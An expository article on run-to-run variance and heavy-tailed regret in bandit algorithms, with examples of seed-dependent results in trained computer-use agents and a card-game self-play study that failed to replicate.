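# Run-to-run variance and catastrophic failures as measures of reliability in adaptive systems

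## What average regret measures and what it leaves out

An adaptive system learns from data that its own choices produce. Examples are a website that tries out headlines on its visitors, a clinical trial that sends more patients to the treatment that seems to work, and a software agent that carries notes from one task to the next. What such a system learns early affects what it tries later, so a small accident near the start can lead two runs of the same system to very different results. Run-to-run variance is the size of the differences in results between runs. A catastrophic failure is a run that falls short of the existing alternative by more than a limit the tester set beforehand. Researchers usually score adaptive systems by their average regret, a measure of lost reward, which can be low even when a few runs go very badly.

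### The multi-armed bandit

The standard model of an adaptive system is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler at a row of slot machines. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári describe it as a game between a learner and an environment that lasts a set number of rounds, called the horizon. In each round the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and the environment returns a reward. Each arm's rewards vary randomly around its own average, which the learner does not know. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked, so picking the arm that looks best gives it no information about the others.

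In an example trial, 1,000 patients arrive one at a time, and an algorithm assigns each of them one of three treatments. A new drug cures 60% of patients, the standard treatment 55%, and a second new drug 40%. The algorithm starts without these figures. A run is one complete execution of the learning system, which here means one pass through all 1,000 patients. When researchers simulate such a trial, a number called the seed determines the program's pseudo-random choices, such as which simulated patients recover. Changing the seed gives a new run of the same system.

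Regret is the reward that a run lost compared with always making the best available choice. Write T for the number of rounds, Nᵢ(T) for the number of times the run chose option i, and Δᵢ for the gap between the best option's average reward and that of option i. Then

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ · Nᵢ(T)

The best option has a gap of zero and adds nothing to the sum. Many papers call this quantity pseudo-regret because it uses the averages of the chosen options and ignores random variation in individual rewards. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, note that this isolates the loss caused by the choices themselves.

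Suppose one run of the trial gives the standard treatment to 100 patients, the weak drug to 30 and the best drug to everyone else. Its regret is 100 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.20 = 11 cures. In another run, the first few patients on the two better treatments happen to do badly, and the trial settles on the weak drug. It gives that drug to 900 patients, the standard treatment to 80 and the best drug to 20, for a regret of 184 cures. Expected regret is the average of R(T) over all the runs that chance could produce. If 95% of runs went like the first and 5% like the second, expected regret would be about 20 cures.

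Regret compares a system with the best option, which nobody knows for certain outside a simulation. People deciding whether to adopt an adaptive system usually want to compare it with a baseline, the system they would otherwise use, measured under the same conditions. In the trial, the baseline is to give all 1,000 patients the standard treatment, which has a regret of 50 cures. A run's gain over baseline is its result minus the baseline's result in the same environment, which here equals the baseline's regret minus the run's. The good run gains 39 cures. The bad run, which happens one time in twenty, loses 134, even though the adaptive system's expected regret of 20 is lower than the baseline's 50. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, have this kind of trial in mind when they call expected regret "only a coarse summary"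 of how an algorithm behaves.

### Why expected regret became the standard score

Expected regret is easy to work with because it is a sum. Each round's loss depends only on the option chosen in that round, and the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the rounds depend on one another. So

E[R(T)] = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)]

and anyone who wants to bound an algorithm's expected regret has only to bound how often, on average, it picks each inferior option. The variance offers no such shortcut. It also includes the covariances between rounds, and in a learning system these can be large, since a run that picks the wrong option now will probably pick it again.

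Cassel et al. observe in *MAB Beyond Cumulative Objective* that someone who knew every reward distribution and cared about the long-run average would keep picking the option with the highest mean. *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives* (2018) covers goals that are not sums of rewards, such as a trade-off between mean and variance. For such goals, the ideal policy is not obvious even when every distribution is known, and an analyst has to work it out before measuring regret against it.

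Expected regret also has a known floor. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does reasonably well across a class of problems has expected regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of T. The rate depends on how hard the options are to tell apart. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, each inferior option adds at least about (2/Δ) · log T, which comes to 37 for a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds. This gave researchers an exact target, and much of the bandit literature has been about reaching it. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, name two prominent algorithms that do. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. KL-UCB computes the highest average that is still plausible for each option, given the data, and picks the option for which it is largest.

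Average regret suits anyone who faces many independent repetitions. A large website may run thousands of headline tests a year, and its owner cares about the total. By the law of large numbers, the average result per test settles near the expected value, and an occasional bad test has little effect. The sponsor of a single clinical trial has no other trials to offset a bad result. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) compares a policy designed only for expected regret to an investment portfolio designed only for expected return. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) argues that, in the extreme case, a high-variance algorithm is unacceptable in practice even if no other algorithm has lower expected regret.

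### Systems A and B

Two hypothetical systems show how much an average can leave out. Each is scored out of 100, say by the percentage of tasks completed, and compared with the same baseline. System A scores 5 points above the baseline in a typical run, with a standard deviation of 1. System B scores 12 points above it in 95% of runs and 60 points below it in the other 5%. A run counts as a catastrophic failure if it scores more than 10 points below the baseline.

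B's mean gain is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 60 = 8.4 points. The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically fall from the mean, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. B's good runs are 3.6 points above its mean and its bad runs are 68.4 below, so the standard deviation is √(0.95 × 3.6² + 0.05 × 68.4²), or 15.7 points. The bad runs account for 95% of the sum under the root. Testing B more often would estimate the standard deviation more accurately but would not reduce it.

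| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain over baseline | 5 | 8.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 15.7 |
| Most common result | about +5 | +12 |
| Runs that lose more than 10 points | practically none | 1 in 20 |

For someone whose results add up over 1,000 independent runs, B is clearly better. Its total will be about 8,400 points, give or take 500, while A's will be about 5,000, give or take 32. Someone with a single run will most likely gain 12 points from B but has a 5% chance of losing 60.

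The standard deviation shows that B's runs differ but gives little idea of how. That depends on the shape of the distribution, especially the tail containing the very bad runs. If a hypothetical System C had normally distributed gains with the same mean and standard deviation as B's, about 12% of its runs would lose more than 10 points, over twice B's rate. But only about one run in 150,000 would lose 60 points or more, compared with one in twenty for B.

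Bandit algorithms show a similar split between typical runs and the tail. *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (2022) describes the typical runs, whose regret over long horizons is approximately normally distributed around its expected value. In the case with a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the formulas give a mean of 37 and a standard deviation of 17. A run that spends half its rounds on the inferior option has a regret of 2,500, more than 140 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would make such a run practically impossible, but Fan and Glynn prove that algorithms tuned to the Lai–Robbins floor have a heavy tail, in which the probability of a regret above x falls only roughly as 1/x.

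Some differences between runs do not affect regret. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (Chen and Lu, 2026) simulated 20,000 runs of Thompson sampling, each 5,000 rounds long, on two identical options that each paid out half the time. Every run had zero regret because neither option was better, but the number of times a run chose the first option varied across nearly the whole range from 0 to 5,000. That matters if the options are people, such as creators whose work a platform recommends, because chance alone then decides who gets the audience.

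Chen and Lu also prove that low regret forces this instability. They multiply the largest standard deviation of any option's count by the expected regret, each at its worst over a class of problems. For any algorithm whose regret per round shrinks to zero, this product must grow at least as fast as T^(3/2). An algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret, which is of order √T, therefore has a worst-case standard deviation of order T, the largest order possible. This happens because low regret requires an algorithm to quickly abandon a slightly worse option, but a limited amount of noisy data cannot distinguish "slightly worse" from "equal". So when options are equal, some runs will behave as though one of them were worse.

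### Three kinds of variation

So far, "variation" has meant differences between whole runs. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from two other kinds of variation in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

Variation between training runs appears when someone trains the same system again with a different seed. B's 5% rate of disasters is an example. Variation within a run is the movement of performance over time while the system learns. Two runs can have the same total loss even if one lost a little every day and the other lost it all in a week. Chan and colleagues measure such slumps by drawdown, the drop from the highest performance so far. Variation between repeated uses remains after learning has stopped, when the same finished system can succeed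 at one attempt and fail at the next. Chan and colleagues compared common algorithms on simulated control tasks and 60 Atari games, and found that those with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that contains all three kinds of variation. A language-model agent built on Qwen3.5-9B worked through a stream of related tasks. It could learn by keeping past attempts in its context (the text the model reads before it acts), by updating its weights, or both. The baseline was the same model without memory of earlier tasks, given the same tasks in the same order. On each new task the agent made 16 attempts with the same context and weights, and the researchers scored them before the agent learned from them. Differences among the 16 attempts are variation between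 uses of a system held fixed for the moment. Changes along the stream are variation within a run, and differences between the five seeds are variation between runs. Each seed set both the task order and the model's random sampling, but execution was not exactly reproducible, so repeating a seed could give a slightly different run.

On 21 file-handling tasks, one version of the agent left the weights alone and stored the best attempt from each round, even a failed one, until its context was full. Its success rates, in percent, were:

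| Seed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agent | 76.8 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 58.6 | 64.6 |
| Baseline | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Gain over baseline | +20.3 | +9.0 | −11.0 | +2.4 | +3.9 |

The mean gain is 4.9 points, almost the same as System A's, but the standard deviation of the gains is about 11, and one run ended 11 points below the baseline. The baseline barely varied between runs, so most of the spread came from the adaptation. Five runs are too few to tell how often such a loss would recur. The two versions of the agent that kept the weights fixed and stored only successful attempts beat the baseline in all 20 of their comparisons, across four sets of tasks.

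Testers can easily mistake repeated uses of one trained system for repeated training runs. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, reports three training seeds and treats the repeated trials of each trained policy as a separate source of randomness. A thousand more trials of one trained policy would measure its success rate precisely but give no information about how the next training run will turn out.

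The same distinction matters after the test, when one trained system serves many people. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each train their own copy of System B independently. About 950 gain 12 points and about 50 lose 60. If a company instead trains B once and installs that one result everywhere, there is a 95% chance that all the hospitals gain 12 points and a 5% chance that they all lose 60. The expected total is 8,400 points in both cases, but the standard deviation of the total is about 500 in the first and 15,700 in the second.

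The mean is therefore enough for a buyer who wants to know which system yields more over many independent runs, or for a theorist who wants to know how fast the expected loss grows with the horizon. It does not give the chance that the next run ends below the baseline, how much that run would lose, or when in the run the loss would come. Long-run guarantees do not provide this information either. Gupta and colleagues point out that an algorithm's regret can settle to its proper growth rate with probability one but take a random, possibly very long, time to do so. To limit the risk of a large loss in one run of fixed length, an analyst needs a bound on the tail of the regret distribution.

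## How a learning algorithm gets a few very bad runs

Most very bad runs start when the best option's first few rewards happen to be low. The algorithm switches to another option and then gathers little or no data that could correct the low estimate. If an inferior option's first few rewards happen to be high, the algorithm keeps picking it, and the new rewards pull its average back down. An algorithm that chooses its own data therefore corrects overestimates much more reliably than underestimates.

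### The feedback loop

The simplest case is the greedy rule, which tries every option once or a few times and from then on picks the one with the highest average so far. Suppose it has to choose between the two better drugs in the example trial, which cure 60% and 55% of patients, and starts by giving each to one patient. There is a 22% chance (0.40 × 0.55) that the 60% drug fails and the 55% drug works. The 60% drug then has an average of 0, while the 55% drug's average can fall but will always stay above 0 because of its one success. Every later patient therefore gets the 55% drug, however long the trial runs.

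*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the same trap and reports that the greedy rule typically has a positive probability of failing permanently. Most of the known exceptions are linear contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information, such as a patient's age, before each choice, and rewards depend linearly on that information. Failures remain fairly likely even when the learner starts with many samples.

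*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) measures how much optimism helps. It models a long line of people who each choose between two options after seeing all earlier results. Nobody explores for the benefit of those who come later. People's estimates can differ from the observed averages, but only within a confidence interval whose width depends on a parameter η. The probability that all but a few people choose the bad option is at least e^(−O(η)), so it shrinks no faster than exponentially as η grows. With any degree of pessimism, the probability is about the same as for people who use the observed averages as their estimates.

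A greedy algorithm can get stuck on an inferior option even when that option's rewards are typical. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves this for problems where the algorithm knows something about how the options' rewards are related. The proof combines two independent events: the initial samples of all the other options mislead the algorithm into preferring the inferior one, called the "decoy", and the decoy's average reward stays close to its true value. When both happen, the algorithm picks the decoy forever, because the rewards it then observes give it no reason to switch.

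Rules that take uncertainty into account can get stuck too. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) considers any rule whose choices depend only on its current estimates and their uncertainty. If one option always gives the same known reward, picking it changes neither the estimates nor their uncertainty, so the rule keeps picking it. Researchers call this incomplete learning.

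Gupta and colleagues give an exact example for a rule designed to explore. One option always pays 1. The better option pays 2/ε with probability ε and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. The rule scores each option by the highest average it could get by reweighting the rewards observed so far, within a margin that widens over time. If the better option's first reward is 0, every reweighting of that single reward also gives 0, and the rule never chooses that option again. With ε = 0.95, the better option pays about 2.11 in 95% of trials, and one run in twenty gets stuck on the worse option. Over 10,000 rounds, such a run has a regret of 9,999. Widening the margin faster would not help, because reweighting cannot produce a reward that has not been observed.

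### An exact example with two options

Practical algorithms usually try each option more than once before favouring one. In website testing, for example, a common method is to show two page layouts equally often for a while and then use the one that did better for the rest of the month. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) analyses this method for two options with normally distributed rewards, a setting simple enough to work out every number.

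Let both options have rewards with variance 1 and let their averages differ by 0.5. The run lasts 10,000 rounds. The algorithm tries each option m times and then commits to the one with the higher observed average. The difference between the two observed averages is itself normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and variance 2/m. The algorithm commits to the wrong option when this difference comes out negative, which has probability

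Φ(−0.5 · √(m/2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A run that commits correctly has a regret of 0.5m, the cost of trying the inferior option m times. A run that commits wrongly has a regret of 0.5 × (10,000 − m).

| Trials of each option (m) | Chance of a wrong commitment | Regret if right | Regret if wrong | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.3% (1 in 44) | 16 | 4,984 | 129 |
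| 72 | 0.135% (1 in 740) | 36 | 4,964 | 43 |
| 128 | 0.003% (1 in 32,000) | 64 | 4,936 | 64 |

With 32 trials, most runs have very low regret, but wrong commitments are common enough to account for most of the mean. With 128 trials, wrong commitments are so rare that they hardly affect the mean. With 72 trials, the mean is nearly as low as possible, but one run in 740 still loses about 4,960.

The formula of Garivier and colleagues gives 71 as the best m for minimising the mean loss. One more trial of each option adds 0.5 to the loss in almost every run, but subtracts nearly 5,000 in the runs that it turns from wrong to right. The extra trial therefore lowers the mean only if it reduces the chance of a wrong commitment by at least about 1 in 10,000. The 71st trial reduces it by slightly more than that and the 72nd by slightly less. After 71 trials of each option, the chance of a wrong commitment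 is still about 14 in 10,000, but eliminating that risk would raise the mean loss.

Committing to the wrong option after an unlucky start does the most harm when the existing system is already the best option. If the company already uses the better layout, the run ends 4,964 behind that baseline. If the company uses the inferior layout, the same run ends 36 ahead, because it showed the better layout 72 times before settling on the one the company already had.

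In practice nobody knows the gap Δ in advance, and without it m can't be sensibly fixed. An algorithm can instead use the data to decide when to stop testing, but Garivier and colleagues prove that any method that ends in a final commitment still has about twice the necessary expected regret. The best such method reaches 4 log T/Δ over long horizons. Algorithms that never commit, but return to the worse-looking option at longer and longer intervals, reach 2 log T/Δ, the Lai–Robbins floor for this problem. In principle such an algorithm can always correct an early mistake, but the correction may come very late, because the algorithm achieves its low mean regret by spending few rounds on whichever option looks worse, and sometimes that option is the better one.

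### Fan and Glynn's theorem

Fan and Glynn prove that every algorithm that reaches the Lai–Robbins floor has this weakness. Their theorem covers most families of continuous reward distributions, including normal distributions with a known variance. For any such algorithm,

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for every x between T^a and a fixed fraction of T, where a can be any number between 0 and 1. The sign ≈ has a loose meaning here. As T grows, the logarithm of the probability divided by the logarithm of 1/x approaches 1. The theorem therefore fixes the exponent of x but leaves out constants and slowly changing factors. In the example with 72 trials, the chance of a wrong commitment is 13.5 times 1/T, and a difference of that size would not count against the theorem.

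Fan and Glynn compare this tail to that of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. A bandit's regret still has a mean, because regret over T rounds cannot exceed T times the largest gap.

One half of the theorem follows easily from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds x with a probability of at most its mean divided by x. A mean regret of 37 thus limits the chance of a regret above 2,500 to 1.5%. Since the mean grows only as log T, the tail cannot be much heavier than 1/x. The more surprising half is that these algorithms do no better than this general limit, at least in the exponent, on any problem in the family, however easy the options are to tell apart.

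### Where the exponent comes from

The proof uses change of measure, a way to calculate the probability of a rare event by considering a different problem in which the event is typical. If two options have normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and averages μ₁ > μ₂, the rare event is a run in which the algorithm chooses option 2 in almost every round.

Now imagine a second problem in which option 1 has a lower average z, below μ₂, and option 2 is unchanged. Here option 2 really is the best, and spending almost all rounds on it is correct. An algorithm at the Lai–Robbins floor will try option 1 about

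n ≈ 2 log T / (μ₂ − z)²

times in the whole run. The further z lies below μ₂, the less data the algorithm needs to set option 1 aside.

The algorithm observes only rewards and has no other way to tell which problem it is in. If option 1's rewards in the original problem happen to look like rewards with an average of z, the algorithm makes the same choices as in the imagined one. The probability that n rewards with a true average of μ₁ look like this is about exp(−n(μ₁ − z)²/2). Putting in the value of n gives

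T^(−((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))²)

This lower bound on the probability of a very bad run holds for every z below μ₂. The exponent is largest in size when z is just under μ₂. As z falls, the fraction approaches 1 and the bound approaches 1/T.

With a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, a z that is 0.5 below μ₂ requires about 74 poor rewards and gives an exponent of −4. A z that is 1 below requires only about 18 rewards, which have to be worse, and gives −2.25. At 4.3 below, a single terrible reward is enough, and the exponent is −1.25. An algorithm has to try an option at least once, so the exponent cannot get much closer to −1 this way in a run of this length. The theorem describes the limit of very long runs, and with a gap this large, 10,000 rounds is still some way short of that limit. With a gap of 0.1, the exponent for one terrible reward is −1.05. Fan and Glynn's simulations of KL-UCB with this smaller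 gap agree with the theory, giving an exponent close to −1 over 7,000 rounds.

The same reasoning explains why overestimating the inferior option hardly matters. For option 2 to look better than option 1, its rewards would have to average 0.5 too high over all 5,000 trials, which has a probability of about e^(−625), or one in 10^271. Underestimating option 1 takes a number of unlucky rewards that grows only as log T, and the probability of that many unlucky rewards is a power of T. Fan and Glynn confirm that large regret arises from underestimating option 1. Even among runs with very large regret, the observed average of the inferior option is almost always close to its true value.

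With more than two options, the second-best one determines the tail. The third-best gets most of the rounds only if the best two both start badly by chance, and their rewards are independent. So for KL-UCB, in the families the theorem covers, the probability that the third-best option gets more than x rounds falls at least as fast as about 1/x².

Fan and Glynn also use the argument in reverse to prove the Lai–Robbins floor itself. If an algorithm explored less than the floor requires in one problem, its tail would be heavier than 1/x in some other problem of the same family, and its expected regret there would grow as a power of T. An algorithm at the floor therefore explores only enough to keep its expected regret under control. Algorithms that explore more have lighter tails and somewhat higher expected regret.

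In simulations, a few very bad runs raise the mean regret well above the median. Gupta and colleagues ran several algorithms 1,024 times each on six problems of 10,000 rounds. One algorithm, R-UCB, picks the option whose observed average plus an exploration bonus is highest. It had the lowest median regret in four of the six problems but a much higher mean than its competitors. The difference between mean and median was clearest where the gaps between options were small. R-UCB is not designed to reach the Lai–Robbins floor, so the theorem does not cover it, but its results show the same split between typical and very bad runs.

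### Higher moments

The p-th moment of regret is the average of R(T)^p over runs, so large losses get more weight as p rises. A run loses a fixed fraction of T with probability about 1/T, and that loss raised to the power p is of order T^p, so such runs alone contribute about T^(p−1) to the p-th moment. Fan and Glynn prove that, for every p above 1, the moment grows at least roughly this fast.

For p = 2, this means that the standard deviation of regret grows at least roughly as √T, while the mean grows only as log T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by ten and log T by 1.5. The spread among typical runs grows only as the square root of log T, so most of the standard deviation must eventually come from runs that a tester will seldom see. The two-option example is an extreme case. With 72 trials of each option, every good run has a regret of exactly 36, so the entire standard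 deviation of 181 comes from the one run in 740 that commits to the worse option.

### When the algorithm's assumptions are wrong

A tail of 1/x is the heaviest possible without the mean growing as a power of T. A small error in the algorithm's assumptions is enough to make the tail heavier than this. Suppose KL-UCB is designed for rewards with a variance of 1, but their true variance is σ² > 1. The algorithm still sets option 1 aside after about n = 2 log T/(μ₂ − z)² poor rewards, because that number depends on the assumed variance. But noisier rewards are more likely to be that poor by chance, with a probability of about exp(−n(μ₁ − z)²/(2σ²)). The division by σ² changes the tail's exponent from −1 to −1/σ².

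| True variance | Exponent of the tail | T to that power, for T = 10,000 | Expected regret grows at least roughly as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as assumed) | −1 | 1 in 10,000 | log T |
| 1.5 | −0.67 | 1 in 460 | T^0.33 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 in 100 | T^0.5 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 1 in 10 | T^0.75 |

The probabilities in the table omit constant factors, so they are useful only for comparison. Fan and Glynn simulated variances from 1 to 4 with a gap of 0.1, and the measured exponents settled near −1/σ² in each case. The result also holds for Thompson sampling designed for normal rewards.

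The algorithm can have the right variance and still go wrong if successive rewards resemble one another. Most bandit algorithms assume that each reward is independent of earlier ones. If an option's rewards depend on their predecessors, a poor start tends to continue, and a few poor rewards in a row are weaker evidence than the algorithm takes them to be. Fan and Glynn work this out for rewards that are either a success or a failure. The best option succeeds 80% of the time in the long run, but its chance of success depends on its previous result. For KL-UCB, the exponents are:

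| Success after a failure | Success after a success | Exponent, gap of 0.10 | Exponent, gap of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | −1.34 | −1.13 |
| 70% | 82.5% | −1.00 | −0.84 |
| 60% | 85% | −0.76 | −0.64 |
| 50% | 87.5% | −0.58 | −0.49 |

The first row describes independent results. In the second, the two chances of success differ by 12.5 percentage points, which is enough to bring the exponent to −1 for a gap of 0.10 and past −1 for a gap of 0.04. Dependence this strong would be hard to notice in a short pilot test. A tester who checks only the average and variance of the rewards would miss it, because neither changes from row to row.

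### Which rewards and algorithms the theory covers

The independent results in the first row have a tail lighter than 1/x because a success-or-failure reward cannot be worse than a failure, so an algorithm abandons the best option only after a series of failures. Normally distributed rewards have no lower limit, so a single one can be bad enough to make an algorithm abandon that option.

In the example trial with T patients, KL-UCB stops treating a cure rate of 55% as plausible for a drug after n failures in a row, once 0.45^n falls below about 1/T. With 1,000 patients, that takes nine failures. The best drug, which cures 60%, fails nine times in a row with probability 0.4^9, or about 1 in 3,800. For general T, the probability is roughly T^(−log 0.4/log 0.45), or T^(−1.15). The tail is lighter than 1/x but still heavy, because it is a power of x. The exponent approaches −1 as the two cure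 rates get closer, and Fan and Glynn prove that this happens in every family they consider.

Discrimination equivalence is the condition that produces the full 1/x tail. Let d(z, μ) be the average evidence that one observation from a distribution with mean z provides against the mean being μ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The condition requires that the ratio d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂) can be made arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing some z below μ₂. This means that rewards can be so low on average that they are almost equally strong evidence against both means. Normal rewards meet the condition, as do continuous families built on a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Families in which the lowest possible reward has a positive probability do not, nor do some continuous families, such as exponential distributions that extend towards negative values.

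All these families have a known shape and one unknown parameter, the average. Panda and Agrawal extend the analysis to much more general classes, where the algorithm may know only that rewards lie between two limits, or only a bound on one of their moments. They prove that a generalised form of KL-UCB reaches the floor for expected regret in these classes and that its tail is no heavier than about 1/x. They also fully prove the corresponding lower bound, which Fan and Glynn had stated but not worked out for general classes.

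The two bounds meet when the class is discrimination equivalent. They also meet when rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, where the tail may be lighter. The bounds leave a gap for the two broad classes just mentioned, because neither is discrimination equivalent. In one of Panda and Agrawal's examples, the best option always gives a reward of exactly 1. Such an option cannot have an unlucky start, so the lower bound gives no information about it. The exact tail in these classes is an open problem, as is the tail of Thompson sampling in this general setting.

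All of these results are theorems about bandits, and they assume a fixed list of options, rewards that follow the same random process throughout the run, and usually an algorithm that achieves a particular lower bound on expected regret. Training a neural network does not in general meet these conditions, so the theorems do not imply a 1/x tail for it. The feedback loop applies to deep learning only by analogy. A network that learns by trial and error can also stop visiting situations where it would have discovered a better strategy, but only measurements of repeated runs can show how often that happens and how much it harms performance.

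## How much runs differ in trained models and agents

Henderson and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018) that results in deep reinforcement learning depend heavily on the random seed and implementation details. In 2026, researchers who repeated the training and testing of AI agents also found large differences between runs, and in some cases traced their sources.

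### Repeated training of a computer-use agent

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), Sahu and Pandey tested Holo3-35B-A3B, an agent that operates a computer. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and picks one action, such as clicking on a point or typing text. They gave it tasks on replicas of five websites and looked for its typical mistake on each. On the copy of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, the agent sometimes placed the correct order and then went on to place another. On the copy of Indeed, a job site, it never clicked the "Remote" filter because it wrongly treated the filter as already on.

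Sahu and Pandey then trained the agent to correct these mistakes, using its own attempts as data. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the right next action from the screenshots, and they updated the agent's weights to make that action more likely. For four of the mistakes, they repeated the update with five seeds. They tested each trained agent on screenshots from fresh attempts, using only those where the correction was needed. Each agent's score is the share of these screenshots where it took the right action.

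| Correction | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | Untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop once the order is placed (Fiverr) | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Click the right form field (Shopify) | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Click the "Remote" filter (Indeed) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Write a headline in an empty field (Mercor) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The five runs on Indeed scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey had recorded no successes in 14 tries at this correction and concluded that training could not teach it. They withdrew that claim after the five runs. They also withdrew a learning curve on another task, in which the success rate rose from 0.47 to 0.82 with more training examples, based on a single run at each size. With three draws of the data at each size, the average did not rise steadily (0.44, 0.25 and 0.40).

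When the Indeed experiment was extended to ten runs, the results formed two clusters. About 40% of the runs scored near 0.09 and about 60% near 0.80, so the mean of roughly 0.5 describes neither group. The evidence for two clusters is suggestive but not conclusive. A statistical test for more than one peak gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, though a comparison of fitted models clearly favoured two groups. With only five runs, the same test gave a p-value of 0.38, which is no evidence of more than one peak.

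Three of the ten runs scored below 0.10. Seven of 23 trained versions of the agent, scored on a narrower set of screenshots, also failed, which is again about 30%. Sahu and Pandey call such runs catastrophic. The training was wasted in these runs, but it did little harm on this measure, because the untrained agent scored only 0.05 on this test and even a run that scored 0.00 was only 0.05 worse.

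However, the measure would miss some kinds of harm. After training on only eight examples, the agent on Fiverr began to stop too early on some unfinished orders. The main test could not detect this because it contained only screenshots on which stopping was correct. A run can therefore score 1.00 on the correction even if it leaves the agent worse at the whole task.

The spread also depends on the model. Sahu and Pandey taught the same click to Fara-7B, a smaller computer-use agent with a different design, and its runs scored between 0.71 and 1.00 with no collapse. They attribute the difference to Holo3 having given the right click almost no probability before training.

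### Where the differences came from

To separate the sources of variation, Sahu and Pandey collected three independent batches of the agent's attempts for each of three corrections and trained on every batch with eight different seeds. On Indeed, the choice of batch explained 48% of the variance in the results, the seed 10%, and differences between the test screenshots about 7%. They attributed the remaining third or so to run-to-run nondeterminism. In one case, they trained an identical configuration twice and got scores of 0.05 and 0.86. Retesting the same trained agent on the same screenshots always gave the same score.

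On the two easier corrections, the batch explained only 16–22% of the variance. These shares are rough because three batches are very few to estimate how much batches differ. But the importance of the batch on Indeed fits another result. The update that averaged 0.53 over the first five runs averaged only 0.29 over the 24 runs on the new batches.

Sahu and Pandey suggest that the batches differed mainly in how many useful corrections they happened to contain. This resembles the bandit algorithm that starts with a few unlucky rewards, since in both cases what the system can learn depends on the chance results of its early attempts. But a bandit's bad start also reduces the data it collects later, whereas this agent learned from each batch once and did not go on collecting.

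Collecting one large batch and training on random subsets of it takes less work than collecting a new batch for every run. When Sahu and Pandey did this on Indeed, the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and none of 24 runs scored below 0.10, compared with three of ten before. If the 24 runs had been independent and each had had a 30% chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only about one in 5,000. But the runs were not independent, because every subset came from the same batch. Such a test estimates how much the system varies given that batch, but not the chance of getting a bad batch. Changing the seed while keeping the training data fixed has the same weakness.

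The server that runs a model can also add variation. In a test of complete tasks, the trained agent succeeded five times out of five and then, with identical settings, failed five times out of five. Sahu and Pandey traced this to a server that reloaded the model before every attempt. The results became stable when they loaded the model once and kept it running. On the LinkedIn replica, the trained agent then completed 8 of 20 attempts and the untrained agent completed none of 15.

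Differences this large make comparisons between single runs nearly worthless. If each system's results have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. Sahu and Pandey calculate that a true improvement of 7.7 percentage points, a size that other researchers have published for such agents, would then appear as a loss 33–44% of the time. It is unknown whether the systems behind those published results vary this much. With a standard deviation of 0.06, as in the Fiverr correction, and normally distributed results, the same improvement would appear as a loss about 18% of the time.

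### A gain that did not replicate

GuanDan is a Chinese card game for two teams of two, in which a match lasts many rounds. In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), Zou, Yuan and colleagues tried to improve a network that learns the game by playing against itself. The usual training signal rewards a move according to the results of its round and of the whole match. Zou and colleagues added a third component, which was how much the round changed the team's estimated chance of winning the match. The estimate came from a separate model that they trained beforehand and then left unchanged.

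The researchers trained the network with and without the added signal, from the same starting point and with the same seeds, so each run had its own baseline. Each run had eight cycles of 250 matches. They compared two networks by having them play pairs of matches with the teams swapped, and scored each pair +1 for two wins, 0 for a split and −1 for two losses. On this scale, 0.02 corresponds to one percentage point in the share of matches won.

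In the first test, each network played 200 pairs against the common starting network. The table gives the new version's result minus the baseline's, along with results from a later test of the same networks on 500 fresh pairs.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs | +0.145 | +0.135 | −0.125 | +0.155 | −0.140 | +0.034 |
| 500 fresh pairs | +0.128 | +0.182 | −0.102 | −0.044 | −0.038 | +0.025 |

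Zou and colleagues then preregistered a replication, fixing the procedure and analysis in advance, and trained five more pairs of networks with seeds 6–10. None of the five showed a gain. The mean was −0.056, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.083 to −0.030. This was a loss of 2.8 percentage points in matches won, compared with the earlier apparent gain of 1.7.

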